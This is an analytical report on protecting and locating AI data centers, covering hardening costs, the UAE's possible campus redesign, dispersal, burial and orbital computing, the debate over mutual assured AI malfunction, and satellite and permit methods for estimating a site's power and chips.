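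The main objection to stronger security is that it adds cost and delay to projects whose owners are already paying heavily for speed. SynMax estimates that a one-gigawatt site would lose $3.5 billion in revenue if it opened three months late. That is more than the $2 billion that the American Security Project thinks the whole country needs to spend on additional cyber and physical defenses by 2030. The $2 billion looks low, since it is about 5% of the cost of one gigawatt-scale site and could hardly pay for air defenses. The American Security Project's study also describes a fully fault-tolerant design that duplicates the power, cooling and AI hardware. At Epoch AI's prices, that would add roughly $38 billion per gigawatt, and developers who are cutting back on diesel generators are unlikely to pay for it.

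Staff checks and a list of the other tenants are easier to justify than more expensive measures, because they cost little and a company can arrange both while it waits for a grid connection. IAPS argues that private companies will still spend too little, because a stolen model would also harm national security and competitors. This is a good reason for a legal minimum, but a weaker one for expensive physical protection, which mainly protects the owner's own property and which the owner can weigh against the price of insurance. Some strategists oppose heavy protection because they think rivals who can sabotage each other's AI projects have reason to hold back.

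According to IAPS, it is also simpler and cheaper to include security in the original design than to add it later, and some features are impossible to add. Stargate UAE's designers can still change most of the campus, although Reuters could not find out how much time or money the changes would take. New Carlisle and Colossus 2 are already running, so their operators would have to retrofit them to meet any new standard.

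## Remote, dispersed and underground sites

A developer can make a data center harder to destroy by building it far from an enemy, splitting it up, defending it, burying it or putting it in orbit. Each option adds expense or delay and leaves something exposed, usually the power supply or the cooling. The UAE has been weighing most of these options for its campus in Abu Dhabi since Iran struck Amazon's Gulf data centers in March 2026.

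### The redesign of the Emirati campus

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announced a 1-gigawatt data center as the start of a single 5-gigawatt campus, which would have covered 26 square kilometers. In September 2026 Reuters reported (in a story carried by The Straits Times) that the project would probably become a network of data centers across the country, a change described by four of its six anonymous sources. Officials had begun reviewing the plan soon after Iran started firing at its Gulf neighbors.

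The first gigawatt, Stargate UAE, will stay at its current site, with some added protection. For the other four gigawatts, officials are considering building some facilities underground and putting those with the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. Three sources said the new design includes drone and missile interceptors and jamming equipment. Another source expected blast-resistant concrete and extra backup power and cooling.

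G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned and that the project's specifics were "subject to continuous review", so its statement doesn't contradict the sources. In late October, G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, was still describing a 5-gigawatt campus, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*. The evidence shows that officials are seriously considering a redesign, but the UAE has not announced one.

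Like the UAE's data centers, Dubai's new airport is under review and may put some facilities below ground, according to *UAE infrastructure moves underground* (Warner, 2026). Daniel Benaim, a former US official for the region, told Reuters that Gulf states had long marketed themselves as safe havens and now need to reassure foreign partners and investors.

### Distance from borders and cities

Distance protects best against short-range weapons, and it does little to protect the UAE, where no place is more than about 500 km from Iran. Officials are considering mountains in the emirates of Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah, which are closer to Iran than Abu Dhabi is.

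Building data centers far from cities mainly protects city residents. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend remote sites for large AI data centers, as the nuclear powers chose for their missile silos. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang is now Meta's AI chief.

Connecting a remote site to the network is cheap. Epoch AI assumes that laying fiber costs $60,000 per km, so a 500 km link would cost $30 million, less than 0.1% of the price of a one-gigawatt site. Supplying power is harder, because a remote site may need a long transmission line or gas pipeline, and nobody can guard every kilometer of either. Oracle's site in New Mexico has already lost time over a pipeline route. Remote sites do usually have plenty of land for later expansion.

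### Splitting the campus

Splitting a campus limits what one successful attack can destroy. Suppose the UAE builds its 5 gigawatts as ten equal sites, and an attack stops one of them for six months. At SynMax's estimate of cloud revenue:

one site of ten: 500 MW × $3.5 million × 2 quarters = $3.5 billion

whole campus: 5,000 MW × $3.5 million × 2 quarters = $35 billion

Spreading computing across ten sites helps less if the attacker has enough drones to hit all ten. Iran hit two Amazon sites in the UAE on the same day. Dispersal within a small country works better against a single raid or a saboteur than against a long war.

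The sites could also fail together if they share a power system. At full capacity the campus could draw power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand (Zanon 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*). If all ten sites drew on the national grid, an attack on a few large power plants could shut down several of them at once. Each site could have its own gas plant, but the plants might still depend on the same pipelines.

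Dispersing a data center across nearby sites costs more mainly because each site needs its own substation, guards and repair crew. Air defenses also have to cover more ground. Connecting the sites is a smaller problem over such short distances, but more sites may mean more copies of a model's weights to protect. Dispersal does make expansion easier, because the owner can add a site without finding room on an existing one.

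### Air defense and stronger buildings

Interceptors and jammers try to stop a weapon before it arrives, while blast-resistant concrete limits the damage from a near miss or a small warhead. Even good air defenses can fail against a large enough attack. If each drone has a 10% chance of getting through and an attacker sends 20, then:

chance that at least one gets through = 1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88%

The 10% figure is only an illustration, and a real defense would get worse as it ran out of interceptors. Jamming doesn't use up ammunition, but it fails against drones that can navigate without radio signals. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that no current defense can protect an above-ground data center from hypersonic missiles.

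Backup power and cooling is one of the more useful items on the Emirati list because concrete can't cover the outdoor cooling equipment or the power lines that feed the site. It is especially useful if the spare equipment stands well away from the main set. A complete second set would cost less than the $12 billion per gigawatt that Epoch AI estimates for everything except servers and network, so it would add less than a third to the cost of the site.

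Delivery time may be a bigger problem than price, because transformers take years to arrive. But spare equipment also helps in ordinary blackouts and breakdowns, so some of the money would be well spent even without an attack.

Air defenses don't hinder expansion much, but a government has to operate them and has few to spare. An interceptor battery that protects a data center in Abu Dhabi can't also protect a distant air base or water plant. These measures are probably the main ones available for Stargate UAE's first phase, because its location is fixed and construction is well under way.

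### Burial

Rock can protect chips from drones and many missiles. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, building a data center deep underground can take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and could cost several hundred billion dollars in total. An ordinary data center takes one to two years to build, so an underground one would take three to ten years.

They cite no source for the multiple, and existing underground data centers are a poor test of it. Reuters notes that companies in the United States, China and Europe have built data centers in disused mines, Cold War bunkers and caves. Those spaces already existed, so the companies skipped what is probably the slowest step. Hendrycks and colleagues also treat existing underground facilities as much smaller than the ones they have in mind. The only two sites with more than a gigawatt of IT power, Colossus 2 and New Carlisle,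 are above ground. A multiple of three to five is plausible for a gigawatt site in freshly cut rock, but it is probably too high for a converted mine with good power and water nearby.

Space for the chips is unlikely to be the main difficulty. A standard Nvidia rack draws about 150 kilowatts once its share of the network is included, so a gigawatt needs about 6,700 racks. They would stand on about 3,300 square meters, less than half a soccer field, although aisles, pumps and power equipment would take several times more. Removing the heat is much harder. If cooling water warms by 10°C on its way through the site, one gigawatt requires:

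water flow = heat ÷ (heat capacity of water × temperature rise)

1 GW ÷ (4,186 joules per kg per °C × 10°C) ≈ 24,000 kg per second

That would fill an Olympic swimming pool in under two minutes. The water has to leave the mountain and release its heat into the air, a river or the sea. The Fujairah mountains are near the coast, so seawater might work there, but the pumps and pipes would be exposed. A large power plant would probably also stay on the surface, because it needs air and has to vent exhaust. An attacker could stop the computing by hitting any of these, though the chips would survive and could run again after repairs.

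Hendrycks and colleagues add that burial doesn't stop hackers or insiders, that saboteurs could strike during the long construction, and that a rival could threaten something else the country values. They also oppose burial because they want rivals to remain able to sabotage one another's large AI projects.

Waiting may cost more than digging. A two-year delay would forgo about $28 billion in revenue per gigawatt at SynMax's rate, though the owner could reduce that loss by using the chips elsewhere in the meantime. The site might also be too small by the time it opened. If the record for power at a single site kept doubling every ten months, a site that matched today's record would have about one twelfth the power of the largest site in three years. Enlarging it would mean more digging, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect a tenfold expansion to be prohibitively difficult.

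The Emirati idea of putting military data inside mountains avoids much of this, because a small system needs little power and gives off little heat. An AI developer could similarly bury a backup copy of its models, since even a frontier model's weights fit on a few drives. This would protect years of work for very little money, though it would not keep the service running.

### Computing in orbit

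Companies mostly want to compute in orbit because power and land are limited on Earth. A satellite in the right orbit is in sunlight almost all the time, so it can run on solar power with little battery storage and no grid connection. It is also out of reach of drones, burglars and local protesters.

Space is cold, but it is a bad place to cool a computer. There is no air or water to carry heat away, so a satellite has to radiate it:

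heat radiated = emissivity × 5.67 × 10^−8 × area × temperature^4

A flat panel at 60°C that radiates 90% as well as a perfect emitter (an emissivity of 0.9) sheds about 1,250 watts per square meter if both sides face empty space. One Nvidia rack would need about 120 square meters of radiator, though it occupies only half a square meter of floor on Earth. The computing hardware at Abilene would need about 0.66 square kilometers of radiator, plus about 2.4 square kilometers of solar panels at 25% efficiency. Real radiators would have to be larger, because the Sun and the Earth warm them. Hotter radiators could be smaller, but chips can't run much hotter.

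Heat already limits Google's first test satellite, which launched on October 1, 2026, and carries four of the company's AI chips (Beals 2026, *Our Project Suncatcher prototype satellite is in orbit*). *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite* (Rojas 2026) reports that the chips will run for only 15 minutes at a time because of the heat, and that the radiators are among the satellite's heaviest parts.

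Weight matters because launches are expensive. PPC Land estimates that orbital data centers could compete with those on the ground at a launch price of $200 per kilogram, compared with roughly $1,500 in 2021. According to Space Insider's *Orbital AI Infrastructure*, launching one H100 on SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket would cost about $74,000, more than the chip itself. At SpaceX's target price for its new rocket, Starship, that would fall to $1,600. Neither figure includes the power and cooling equipment.

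The number of launches is a tighter limit. SpaceX is aiming for Starship to carry about 100 tons per flight. Nvidia's racks weigh more than a ton each, so one flight could carry fewer than 100 of them, or at most 15 MW of computing. SpaceX wants to add 100 GW of orbital computing a year, which would take more than 6,700 flights with ordinary racks, not counting solar panels and radiators. Hardware designed for space could be lighter, but SpaceX still expects to need thousands of launches a year. *Starmind* (Canales, 2026) counts about 145 Starship launches a year that regulators have approved or cleared, and notes that Starship has reached orbit only twice.

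| | In orbit in late 2026 | Next step | Long-term plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Project Suncatcher | One satellite with four chips | Two more satellites in 2027, to test the link between them | No date for a working system |
| SpaceX, Starmind | None known to be operating | First satellites as early as 2028, by its own plan | Up to 1 million satellites |

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licensed Starmind, SpaceX's planned constellation of up to one million orbital data center satellites, on November 25, 2026. *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026) describes satellites 70 to 75 meters across. The license requires one working satellite by November 2033, 100,000 by 2035 and the full number by 2040, according to EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan for Up to 1 Million Orbital* (2026). The 2028 date comes from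 SpaceX's stock market filing (Fortune, 2026). But SpaceX warned investors that the technology is unproven and may never make money (Via Satellite, 2026).

Canales expects a pilot fleet at most. He found four independent estimates that put the cost of computing in orbit at about one and a half to more than three times the cost on the ground. He once worked for Viasat, a satellite company that opposed the license, but the launch figures don't depend on his opinion. The FCC accepted SpaceX's plan for avoiding debris only for satellites below 600 km, and the company wants to put nearly all of its satellites higher.

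Satellites can still be attacked. Several countries have shot down their own satellites in tests, and debris from one wreck can hit others. A million satellites would be hard to destroy one by one, but a pilot fleet would not be. The FCC (2026) notes that Starmind would rely mainly on laser links between satellites, including those of SpaceX's Starlink network. But its users and control stations would still be on the ground, where hackers and saboteurs could reach them. Failed chips would also be hard to replace.

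Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, thinks people will see orbit as a more normal place for data centers in "a decade or so", according to Quartz (2026). For now, SpaceX is planning far more capacity on the ground. Elon Musk said the company could add about 10 gigawatts there in 2027, EconoTimes reports.

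## Whether data centers should be left open to sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that peace between the great powers may depend on each one's ability to sabotage the others' AI development, a standoff they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). So they think it would be a mistake to bury the data centers of the largest AI projects or surround them with air defenses.

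### Why each side would hold back

A country that alone had superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly every mental task) could develop new weapons faster than its rivals could respond, and might even find a way around their nuclear forces. If it lost control of the AI, its rivals would be in danger too. Either risk would make them want to stop the project, and promises of peaceful use would not reassure them. The danger comes from the size of the lead, so two countries that advanced at about the same pace would have less to fear from each other.

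Rivals could probably stop such a project, too. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) points out that frontier data centers are hard to hide underground, that security at most AI companies is lax, and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A government that knew this would expect rivals to sabotage any rush for a decisive lead, so it would hold back.

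Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe the possible attacks as an escalation ladder, a series of steps from mild to severe. A government starts by spying on the rival project to learn how far it has come. It can then secretly sabotage the project, for example by having hackers or insiders corrupt a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. If that fails, it can openly launch cyberattacks on cooling systems or nearby power plants. The next step is missile strikes on data centers, though they think these would probably be unnecessary. The most severe step is to threaten things unrelated to AI. The lower steps are already possible, as the Volt Typhoon break-ins at American utilities showed.

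The name mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return. Under MAIM, however, a state threatens to sabotage a rival's AI project before it succeeds, rather than to retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. The saboteur doesn't have to admit responsibility, because the fear of sabotage can deter a government that doesn't know who would carry it out.

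Losing the project may not be much of a punishment, however. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary for the research organization RAND, objected that a government that halts its own project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a government that holds back gains and loses nothing, while one that races either gains a lead or suffers sabotage and pays some extra cost, such as ruined buildings. Racing stops being worthwhile only if:

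chance that sabotage succeeds > value of the lead ÷ (value of the lead + extra cost of sabotage)

If the extra cost equals the value of the lead, sabotage has to succeed more than half the time to be a deterrent. If the extra cost is a quarter of that value, the success rate has to exceed 80%, and if there is no extra cost, no threat of sabotage is enough. Even the price of a gigawatt-scale site is small to a government that expects lasting military dominance. Unless that government also feared a wider war, sabotage would have to be almost certain to work, and even modest hardening could make the threat too weak to deter it.

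Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage would be useful even against a government determined to race, because it would slow the project, force the government to spend money on protection, and reveal its intentions if it refused to negotiate. This is a weaker claim than the original, since a rival that is slowed has not been deterred.

### Two rules for where and how to build

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang draw two rules from nuclear strategy. The first is to build data centers far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people and put the attacked government under less pressure to retaliate heavily.

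The second rule is not to fortify the data centers. Rivals might see a heavily protected project as a bid for dominance and attack before the defenses were finished. Hendrycks and Khoja object in particular to hardening that others could see as "a drastic escalation", which seems to allow fences and ordinary guards. The closest Cold War precedent is the 1972 treaty that limited American and Soviet missile defenses, leaving each country exposed to the other's missiles.

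The two rules draw on different parts of nuclear strategy. Missile silos were remote, but their builders reinforced them heavily so that some missiles would survive a first strike. Both sides left their cities exposed. Hendrycks and colleagues want data centers to be remote, as the silos were, but exposed to attack, as the cities were.

The rule against fortifying also applies to computer security. Barnett and Scher (2025) note in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that security would have to be strong enough to keep models away from terrorists and criminals, yet weak enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage the project. That range is narrow, and the standards IAPS wants for AI data centers would eventually exceed it, because they aim to stop the most capable states.

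The United States would also have to invest in offensive capabilities. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* calls for it to expand its ability to launch cyberattacks so that rivals take the threat seriously.

### The case for hardening

Other strategists think the same exposed buildings tempt rivals to attack. Karl Mueller, who also co-wrote the RAND commentary, sets out the options for preventing an attack in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). A country can threaten to retaliate, reassure its rivals that they have nothing to fear, or protect its AI projects so that an attack would probably fail. Protection includes air defense, concealment, hardening and spare capacity elsewhere.

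Mueller sees difficulties with protection. The owner pays most of the cost in advance, and partial protection may achieve little because an attacker can target any remaining weak point. Some attacks, such as hacking, are also so cheap that a government might try them even if they are unlikely to succeed. But he writes, "One cannot maximize both protection to deter and vulnerability to reassure."

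Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues for protecting data centers. In his view, nuclear peace lasted because neither side could win by striking first, and MAIM reverses that logic by making the first strike a routine threat. He would have the United States disperse, conceal and harden its AI infrastructure, and invite China to join a formal promise that neither country will attack the other's AI projects. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want to make the AI industry more resilient, to discourage attacks without slowing American progress. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most mental work.

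The table compares the designs that follow from each view. Most of it comes from *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, in which Oscar Delaney, a researcher at IAPS, lists recommendations for both views without endorsing either set. The additions are from Mueller and Mazarr.

| Choice | To keep sabotage possible | To make sabotage fail |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Remote, away from military and civilian infrastructure | Possibly near civilians, to make retaliation more believable |
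| Buildings | Not fortified | Hardened in advance |
| Layout | A few large sites | Training spread over many sites |
| Cybersecurity | Short of what would stop the most capable states | Strong enough to stop them |
| Openness | Rivals can see the project | Concealment |
| Policy | Plans for sabotaging a rival's project | Commitment to severe retaliation |

If a data center is near a city, as in the first row, a rival may conclude that an attack would kill many people and provoke a heavy response. Mueller mentions building there as a way to make threats more credible, but it would use the city's residents as a shield.

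The two sides disagree mainly about whether the greater danger is a government racing because nobody can stop it or a government attacking because it easily can. Some measures help whichever side is right. Mueller singles out better methods for identifying who carried out an attack, which would discourage secret sabotage without threatening anyone.

Protecting data centers against theft is partly separate from protecting them against sabotage. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes sites that would protect models from the most capable states, partly with hardware that lets data flow in only one direction. The sites would run finished models for national security and emergency work. A country could build a few of them and leave its training sites open to sabotage, as long as rivals could still see what it was training.

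### Delaney's 25%

Delaney breaks the MAIM argument into three premises and gives each a probability, assuming the United States is the leader and China is the saboteur.

| Premise | His estimate |
|---|---|
| China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | 70% |
| If so, China will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months | 60% |
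| If both hold, the United States will back down to avoid a world war | 60% |

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25

He describes the premises as largely independent, but multiplying his estimates gives the probability that all three are true even if they aren't, because each later estimate already assumes that the earlier premises hold. Independence would matter if his 60% for the second premise and his estimate for the third didn't assume this. The chance of all three could then be anywhere from 0% to 60%, depending on how the premises were correlated.

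The premises affect one another. Delaney notes that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight back, so anyone who lowers the third estimate should probably lower the second as well. The result is also sensitive to small changes, rising to 39% if every estimate is ten points higher and falling to 15% if every estimate is ten points lower.

The calculation also leaves out the case in which the threat works best. If the United States were so sure of sabotage that it never raced, China would have no reason to attack. The second premise would then be false even though deterrence had succeeded, so 25% may be too low. But a six-month delay falls far short of the original argument's conclusion that no country will develop superintelligence alone.

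Other authors give reasons to doubt the first premise. In the same collection as Mueller's chapter, the political scientist James Fearon argues that even AGI could not reliably disarm a well-prepared nuclear power, because the attacker would have to find every submarine and mobile launcher with no way to rehearse the operation. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes, also argues that the first country to build AGI would not automatically dominate its rival.

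Yet Stokes wants the US government to rehearse when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and he discusses strikes on Chinese data centers as one option. Mueller stresses that governments act on what they believe about AI, and a mistaken fear could still start a war.

### Unclear red lines

Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI development has no red line as obvious as a missile launch is in nuclear deterrence. The United States could enlarge its training runs gradually, and China might never find a moment that justified an attack.

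Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a large fleet of AI systems designing its successors without human involvement is a clear enough line. They expect that process to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to act. They also argue that vague lines can deter. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested exactly how destructive it would have to be.

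That comparison is only partly convincing. A nationwide blackout is obvious to everyone, while only the company can easily tell how much of its research its AI systems do. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Jason Ross Arnold, AI Frontiers, 2025) describes two possible errors. American officials might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and mistake it for an attempt to build superintelligence quickly. Or they might miss a real advance that needed few chips, much as DeepSeek's R1 model surprised them in January 2025.

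Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. Governments would fear each other either way, but one that has followed MAIM's rule against fortifying its data centers is easier to attack by mistake. Hendrycks and Khoja's better answer is that the threat of sabotage would push governments to accept inspections.

### The risk of a wider war

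Wildeford and Delaney point out that in 2018 the US government declared it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China might therefore decide that sabotage was too dangerous, and its threat of sabotage would no longer be credible. A missile strike would be riskier still because, as Delaney notes, China's long-range missiles seem unable to deliver a conventional strike that the United States would recognize as non-nuclear.

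The RAND commentary warns of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", and Mazarr adds that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hundreds is a reasonable count for a whole industry, but a saboteur may need to stop only one project. OpenAI, for example, uses four of the eight largest current and planned sites. Hitting those four would still mean a missile attack on the American mainland, and OpenAI could try to resume the work on rented chips elsewhere.

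Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the race itself causes this danger and that an agreed escalation ladder would reduce it. Small acts of sabotage would warn a rival before anyone fired a missile, and both governments could keep talking in the meantime. Hendrycks and Khoja also regard sabotage of a bid for total dominance as self-defense. But the ladder only works if both sides understand it the same way, and Wildeford and Delaney found little sign that governments think in these terms. Another problem, according to Mueller, is that attacks small enough to hide are the hardest to deter, though they may also do the least damage.

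### Projects that survive an attack

A country could try to build its AI project to survive sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that protecting everything would take so much time and money that the country would fall behind. This is a good argument against burying data centers, because burial could delay a gigawatt site by years.

Cost is a weaker argument against dispersing data centers, because linking distant sites costs little compared with building them. Companies may split their largest training runs across sites anyway to find enough power, so the United States could unintentionally end up with a design that resists sabotage.

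A defender of MAIM, commenting under Wildeford and Delaney's article, suggested that governments might agree to keep their chips concentrated. Those governments would be asking developers to give up electricity they could get elsewhere so that a rival could attack them more easily. Even if developers dispersed their chips, large sites would still be visible and each would need a power supply. A saboteur with enough access could disrupt several at once, or corrupt the training run, which would spread the damage to every site.

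### Data centers that also serve civilians

The American Security Project warns that interruptions at data centers could put vital national functions at risk, because government agencies and infrastructure operators increasingly rely on AI. If a site also serves customers, an attack meant to stop one training run could therefore disrupt services unrelated to the AI race. The targeted government might see this as an attack on its economy.

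Building far from cities does little about this, since a hospital in New York can depend on a model running in rural Texas.

Hendrycks and Khoja do not answer this objection directly. The 2025 paper proposes that governments learn to tell dangerous projects from ordinary use, with help from inspections, so that they can spare data centers that only run consumer services. Arnold doubts that the United States or China could make that distinction accurately and quickly enough.

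The distinction would be easier to draw if developers trained and served their models at separate sites. But they could then no longer move chips between the two jobs, and sabotage at a site that several companies share, such as Colossus 2, would probably still interrupt all of them.

### What the Gulf strikes show about deterrence

Iran's bombing of Amazon's data centers in 2026 weakens the objection that MAIM would violate current norms. Wildeford and Delaney had written that governments considered missile attacks on data centers unacceptable, and Delaney had written that strikes on civilian AI projects were far outside current norms. The United States has also reportedly attacked an Iranian data center. Vogt and Kollars (2026), in *Data Center Warfare*, expect the largest AI campuses to become high-value targets in future wars.

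The strikes are much weaker evidence of how nuclear powers would act. Iran has no nuclear weapons, and neither do the UAE and Bahrain, where the sites stood. The war had also already begun, so the strikes did not start a conflict that either side was trying to avoid. Bombing a campus in Indiana in peacetime would be a much harder decision for China. Hendrycks and Khoja's comparison has the same limitation, because the United States attacked Iran's nuclear program without fear of nuclear retaliation.

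The Gulf may be a better guide to what would happen if a war broke out for other reasons. In a war over Taiwan, for example, Mueller suggests that either side might attack the other's AI industry to weaken its economy or armed forces. Delaney thinks strikes on American AI sites would seem less outlandish once fighting had started. A campus in a partner country would probably be the easier target, since an attack there would not hit American soil.

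Iran was retaliating for an attack on itself, not trying to hold back a rival's AI, so the UAE could not have removed the threat by slowing its AI program. The defenses that Emirati officials are considering would also make the campus harder for China to sabotage, so following the rule against fortifying would leave the UAE's data centers exposed to Iran.

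## Finding and measuring data centers from outside

A government that wants to deter, sabotage or limit a rival's AI project has to know where the rival's data centers are and how big they are. Analysts can work out much of this from the equipment outside the buildings, at least for large sites whose owners aren't hiding them.

### How analysts find a site

Epoch AI starts its search for data centers with company announcements, news reports, social media and commercial databases. These sources may name only a county. After The New York Times reported on Amazon data centers in Mississippi, the researchers searched images of Madison County, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognized the buildings because they resembled those at Amazon's site in Indiana. They also came across Amazon and Microsoft data centers while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus campus in Ohio.

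From above, a data center looks much like a warehouse, apart from its outdoor cooling units, backup generators and substation. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites are sharp enough to show land clearing and new roofs. Counting the cooling fans requires commercial images with pixels of 30 cm or less.

Permits show some details that images don't. US air-pollution permits list the backup generators and often include blueprints and the planned number of buildings. However, plans change, and developers may use unfamiliar names. Meta, for example, kept a project quiet by using a holding company called Wildcat LLC, according to Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers*. Epoch AI's directory covered an estimated 15% of the world's AI computing in November 2025, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, and the share has since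 tripled.

### From cooling fans to chips

The cooling equipment has to carry away the chips' heat, so it gives a clue to their power:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other equipment, such as power supplies and lighting. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of each cooling unit from its type, its size, and the number and diameter of its fans, using a model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products.

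Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, shows how this works. An image of one building shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and the model puts their combined capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit gives the water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute. By the industry's rule of thumb, every 3 gallons a minute carries away 4,396 watts:

144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 212 MW

The two results nearly match, but they measure only how much heat the towers could remove. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) puts each building at 79 MW of IT power, well under half of that capacity. Google may have installed spare cooling, or the towers may serve more than one building. An analyst who has only a tower count could therefore greatly overestimate a site's power.

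Combining several kinds of evidence reduces the error. Epoch AI's usual margin of error is a factor of 1.4, so the estimate of 237 MW for Omaha's three running buildings corresponds to a range of about 170 to 330 MW. One estimate in five is off by more than that factor.

The largest mistakes come from misidentifying the equipment. Epoch AI once calculated 1.5 gigawatts for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, which was unrealistic for a building of its size, because its researchers had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

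The last step is to convert power to chips, usually by guessing the type from what the owner was buying about three months before the site opened. In Omaha, that guess matters more than the power estimate:

| Building | Estimated opening | IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 MW | 40,000 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 MW | 48,000 |
| 3 | June 2026 | 79 MW | 111,000 |
| 4 | January 2028 | 79 MW | 304,000 |
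| 5 | July 2028 | 79 MW | 401,000 |

Building 3 would have less than half the estimated computing capacity if Google had filled it with the same chips as Building 2. The opening dates are also inferences. Epoch AI assumed that Building 3 opened at the end of June because an image from mid-May showed little work left to do.

### What images showed at Ajman and Colossus

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares company statements about two sites with satellite images of them. In October 2024 Khazna, an Emirati data center company, announced that it had broken ground on a 100 MW site in Ajman, in the UAE. An image from the day before confirms that work had begun. The company planned to open the site by the third quarter of 2025.

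On April 21, 2025, Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete. But an image from April 3 shows that the foundations were unfinished. The steel frame was only nearing completion around August. According to the study, Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". In the same April statement, the company moved completion of the first phase to December 2026, which fits the images much better.

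The other case is xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis. According to the study, xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs from a specially commissioned airplane flight showed 35 there by April 2025. After residents complained, xAI began removing the extra turbines. In July it received approval for 15 permanent ones. Satellite images can also show turbines, and one from October shows 12.

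The Colossus images also helped to estimate the site's power. The local utility had said that one new substation would supply about 150 MW. Because a third substation was about the same size, the study estimated that it would supply another 150 MW, which agrees with the utility's plans. Epoch AI's estimate from the cooling equipment was much less precise, at 200 to 500 MW.

Both cases began with a known location. According to the study, images are much better for following construction than for finding a data center from scratch, and recent high-resolution images can cost thousands of dollars each.

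### What heat images add

An ordinary image can show that a building looks finished, but not whether the chips are running. Thermal satellites measure the heat from chillers, substations and roofs. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) advertises images with a resolution of 3.5 meters, sharp enough to show which buildings are active and which parts of an electrical yard are under load. SatVu sells these images to investors who want to know whether a project has opened on time.

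One 50 MW building in Vineland, New Jersey, had a reported start date of October 2025. Drone photographs from March 2026 show its rooftop cooling fully installed, but SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* lists the building as not operational after a thermal review.

Heat doesn't reveal what the computers are doing, however. SatVu's example of an electrical yard is at a Bitcoin mine in Texas, which also runs thousands of chips around the clock. None of the methods can tell training from inference or show who is using the chips. Images taken during construction may show where the racks will go, but finding out what the chips are working on requires checks inside the building.

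### How a government could hide a site

Most of these methods rely on owners filing permits and advertising their projects, which a government breaking an international agreement would not do. The simplest way to avoid attention is to build small. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that analysts can find most sites above about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, if nobody is trying to hide them. A site that size fits in a building of 2,000 square meters, where a row of cooling towers looks out of place. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container.

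The 10 MW limit applies to power, so a small site can hide more computing as chips improve. At Abilene's ratio of computing to power, 10 MW of IT power supports about 12,000 H100-equivalents. At the ratio projected for Omaha's fourth building, it would support about 38,000.

A government could also split its computing among many small sites and use decentralized training. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think a state could probably hide clusters of 5,000 chips. Each cluster would draw about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes, and twenty would hold 100,000 chips. Scher and Thiergart argue that a government determined to cheat could afford this even if splitting the work raised the cost by 30%.

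Larger sites need to be disguised. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) considers an ordinary industrial building the easiest disguise, because deliveries and staff there attract no attention. An existing factory or Bitcoin mine would also explain a large, steady demand for electricity, and some US mines draw up to 500 MW. The cooling need not be obvious either. Amazon's standard buildings have no visible fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of its Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips draw more power.

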